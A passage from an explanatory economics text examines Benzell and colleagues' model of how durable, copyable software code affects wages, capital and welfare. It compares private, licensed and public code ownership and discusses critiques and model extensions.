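When firms can copy code, splitting the same capital among more firms raises total output, which doesn't happen in the original model. Under the square-root recipe, one firm with 4 units of capital and 9 of code makes 6 units of goods. If four firms split the capital and each copies all the code, each has 1 unit of capital and 9 of code and makes 3 units of goods, for a total of 12. Sixteen firms would make 24. Something has to limit the number of firms, so Benzell and colleagues add a fixed cost, C, that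 each firm pays in every period. It stands for overheads and the cost of finding a new way to apply AI.

They also give each firm a free endowment of public code, written here as Ā to distinguish it from the total stock, A. Without this endowment, private code would give the economy no reason to have more than one firm, since every extra firm would mean paying the fixed cost again. With it, firms enter until the free code is worth exactly what entry costs:

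Ā × m = C

The rent on a unit of code, m, equals its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. Benzell and colleagues set the cost of starting a firm, C, at 0.055 and the free code each new firm gets, Ā, at 0.25. The rent must therefore be 0.22, which makes the free code worth exactly what the firm costs to start. If the rent were 0.30, a new firm would pay 0.055 for code worth 0.075. More firms would enter, bringing more free code with them, and the rent would fall. If the rent were below 0.22, firms would close and their free code would go out of use.

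As long as code is private, the rent stays at 0.22 however durable code becomes. The interest rate stays the same too, because a fixed rent means a fixed ratio of capital to code. When δ rises, coders earn the old rent plus the value of future rights, so their pay can only go up. Free entry, rather than copying, prevents the fall in wages that drives the central example.

### Three ways to own code

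In all three simulations, φ is 0.5 and services need both kinds of worker. The code retention rate, δ, rises from 0 to 0.25, rather than to 0.7 as in the central example. The table shows the long-run results. The changes in capital are calculated from the model's equations, and the other figures are as published.

| Long-run change | Private, one firm at a time | Private, licensed to all firms | Public |
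|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | −11.3% | −20.8% | +43.4% |
| Capital | +6% | +10% | −17% |
| High-tech welfare | +6.5% | +11.5% | −9.7% |
| Low-tech welfare | +6.5% | +11.5% | +8.0% |

When only one firm at a time can use each piece of code, high-tech pay jumps 10.2 percent after adjusting for prices and later settles 6.5 percent above its old level. People already retired lose 1.8 percent, because services cost 8 percent more and their savings earn no extra interest. As private code accumulates, some firms close, which removes enough free code to keep the rent at 0.22.

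Licensing makes a piece of code more valuable because every firm pays for it. In the long run, the price of a surviving unit is

p = m × N / (1 + r − δ)

where N is the number of firms. High-tech pay, measured in goods, ends about 24 percent higher, compared with 13 percent when only one firm can use the code. There are fewer firms because each one can use all the old code, and because buying the rights to that code takes savings away from equipment. Retired people lose 2.6 percent when the change happens.

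If code becomes public, its writers collect one period's rent and nothing afterwards. A rise in δ therefore does nothing at first, since it gives nobody a reason to write more code. In the next period, each new firm gets its endowment and all the surviving code as well, so the entry condition becomes

(Ā + δ × A(t−1)) × m = C

Firms now get more free code for the same fixed cost, so they can break even at a lower rent. The number of firms more than doubles, and coders' pay falls. The share of high-tech workers who write code drops from 35.5 percent to about 5 percent.

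Having hired so few coders, this generation leaves little code to the next, which has to hire coders again. Solving the equations period by period gives coding shares of about 5, 32, 13 and 28 percent for successive generations, before the share settles at 22.9 percent. (The 2018 text describes a long-run rise of 12.6 percent in this share. The equations give a fall of 12.6 percentage points, so the published sign appears to be wrong.)

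Public code removes one cause of the capital shortage in the central example, because the young no longer spend part of their savings on old code. Capital still falls because high-tech workers earn less. Their pay ends up 23.4 percent lower measured in goods, or about 16 percent lower after allowing for cheaper services. Low-tech workers' pay buys almost exactly what it did before, and their 8 percent gain comes from higher interest on their savings.

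### Does mandatory open source backfire?

In the abstract of the February 2015 version, Benzell and colleagues warn that "mandating open-source technology" can make matters worse. They argue that firms will rely on free code instead of hiring coders, which reduces wages, saving and eventually capital. In their simulation, public code lowers long-run national income by 8 percent.

That figure, like the 28 percent fall in the central example, measures income in goods. Services become about 16 percent cheaper, and after the price adjustment that Benzell and colleagues adopted later, national income is within about 0.1 percent of where it started. With these numbers, public code mostly moves income from high-tech to low-tech workers. Benzell and colleagues write in 2018 that it is easy to find other numbers for which both groups lose.

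The best test of an open-source rule is to compare public code with licensed code, because firms can copy the code in both cases. Code that only one firm can use is a different technology, and no law could make it shareable. The comparison supports the warning. In the long run, high-tech workers are about 19 percent worse off with public code than with licensed code, and low-tech workers are about 3 percent worse off. Low-tech workers still gain from durable public code, but they would gain slightly more if its writers could charge for it.

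The short run is kinder to public code. The equations give a gain of about 12 percent for everyone working when δ rises, because their pay stays the same and they retire when interest rates are high and services are cheap. In the next generation, high-tech workers lose about 19 percent and low-tech workers gain about as much. Benzell and colleagues also count the larger number of firms as an advantage, since many governments worry about the power of a few technology companies. (The introduction to the January 2019 version credits intellectual property protection with encouraging entry, but the simulations in the same paper have the opposite result.)

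Two simplifications in the model favour private ownership. First, licensing costs nothing, and every firm uses all the code and pays what it adds to the firm's output. In practice, someone who owns a program with no close substitute can often earn more by raising the price and losing some customers, even though serving them would cost nothing. Second, free code doesn't help anyone write new code. Programmers often build on public libraries, which in the model would raise z, the amount of code each coder writes. A rise in z benefits later generations, so an open-source rule might do less harm than it does in the simulation, or even some good.

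These simulations also don't prove that private ownership prevents immiserating growth, because the original model, which has no entry and no copying, produces no long-run loss when φ is 0.5 and δ rises only to 0.25. In that model, high-tech workers end up about 1 percent better off and low-tech workers about 8 percent better off.

The protection also depends on new firms continuing to enter the industry. Benzell and colleagues point out that if a few large companies dominated it and the number of firms were fixed, the rent on code would fall as code accumulated, and immiserating growth would again be possible. The same could happen if the cost of entry rose with the number of firms.

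Free entry protects the rent only while there are firms left to close. At the start, the free endowments make up 62 percent of all the code in use, so firm closures can offset a lot of new private code. But when only one firm can use each piece of code, the equations imply that the number of firms would shrink to zero if δ reached about 0.6, which is below the central example's 0.7. No free code would then be left to remove, and the rent could fall. With licensing, about a fifth of the firms remain even at 0.7, and the rent is still 0.22.

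### Factories and paintings

All three arrangements still assume that old code is a perfect substitute for new code. The mathematician Carter Price questioned this in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Is a line of code more like a factory or a painting?* (2015). If code is like a factory that never wears out, each addition to the stock makes the next one less valuable. Nobody has to write Tetris again, except perhaps to move it to another machine. But people still pay to see new films after more than a century of filmmaking, and programmers still make new games although Tetris exists.

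Price's argument works well for games, which people buy partly because they are new. It works less well for the code in this model, which firms use to make goods, because a company whose payroll program works has little reason to want a different one. Most software probably falls between these cases, since a company may keep its payroll program for decades and still pay for a program that does something new. The more buyers want new programs in addition to the ones they have, the less a free copy of an old program hurts the person writing the next one, and the weaker the case against open source.

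### Switching between techniques

The 2015 version also has an extension in which the recipe for goods can change. Output is

Y = K^α × A^(1−α)

and α, the weight on capital, can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. In practice, the best choice is always one of the two ends. With 9 units of capital and 4 of code, an α of 0.5 gives 6 units of goods and an α of 0.3 gives about 5.1. If the quantities are reversed, 0.5 still gives 6 but 0.3 gives about 7.1. The economy should therefore use the capital-intensive technique when it has more capital than code, and the code-intensive one when it has more code.

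Benzell and colleagues set φ at 0.9 and raise δ from 0 to 0.6. The economy starts with plenty of capital and uses the capital-intensive technique. Code builds up until, in the fourth period, producers switch to the code-intensive technique. Code's share of revenue rises from 50 to 70 percent, which raises wages and saving. The added saving increases capital so much that producers switch back one period later. Wages then fall, capital slowly becomes scarcer relative to code, and the cycle begins again.

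How well high-tech workers do in this economy depends heavily on the luck of when they are born. Those who are young during a code-intensive period earn high wages and then high interest in retirement, while those who are young during a capital-intensive period get low wages and low interest. With a lower φ, capital wouldn't recover enough for producers to switch back, and they would use the code-intensive technique permanently.

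Since a period lasts about 30 years, Benzell and colleagues compare these cycles to the "long waves" of boom and bust proposed by the economists Nikolai Kondratiev and Joseph Schumpeter, though they acknowledge that there is little evidence for such waves. Unlike the swings under public code, the model's cycles don't die out on their own. Computing the path requires fixing the technique permanently at some date several hundred periods in the future.

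The abrupt switches depend on a questionable step in the calculation, which assigns a single technique to the whole economy in each period. Competing firms would use both techniques whenever the ratio of capital to code was between about 0.65 and 1.5, because they could make more goods that way. With 1 unit of capital and 1 of code, for example, either technique alone makes 1 unit of goods. If some firms use the capital-intensive technique with most of the capital, and others use the code-intensive technique with most of the code, together they can make about 1.02. Within that range of ratios, the rent on code and the interest rate would stay constant while firms gradually moved from one technique to the other. Wages wouldn't jump as they do in the simulation, and much of the cycle might disappear.

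Benzell and colleagues kept the extension in the April 2017 version but had dropped it by October 2018. In a footnote to the 2018 version, they mention that it could produce both immiserating growth and long cycles.

### Code that replaces labour or equipment

An appendix to the 2018 version models an economy with one product, where each worker can do ordinary work, write code that replaces labour, or write code that replaces capital. All three jobs pay the same. Ordinary workers and labour-replacing code are perfect substitutes, as are equipment and capital-replacing code. Software companies pay a fixed cost to operate, and each extra coder they hire adds less than the one before.

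Benzell and colleagues then compare steady states with different retention rates for the two kinds of code. Long-run welfare falls if labour-replacing code becomes more durable, because lower wages reduce saving and capital, as in the central example. It rises if capital-replacing code becomes relatively more durable, because code takes over work that would otherwise need equipment. The saving propensity in this example is 0.8, so later generations can lose even when people save most of their income.

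Economists call technological change "directed" when people choose which kind of technology to develop. Here people choose which code to write, but the authors decide which kind becomes more durable, and the result depends on that decision. The appendix also adds ordinary workers to goods production, where the main model has none. These workers are perfect substitutes for labour-replacing code, so they can't use it as a tool that makes them more productive.
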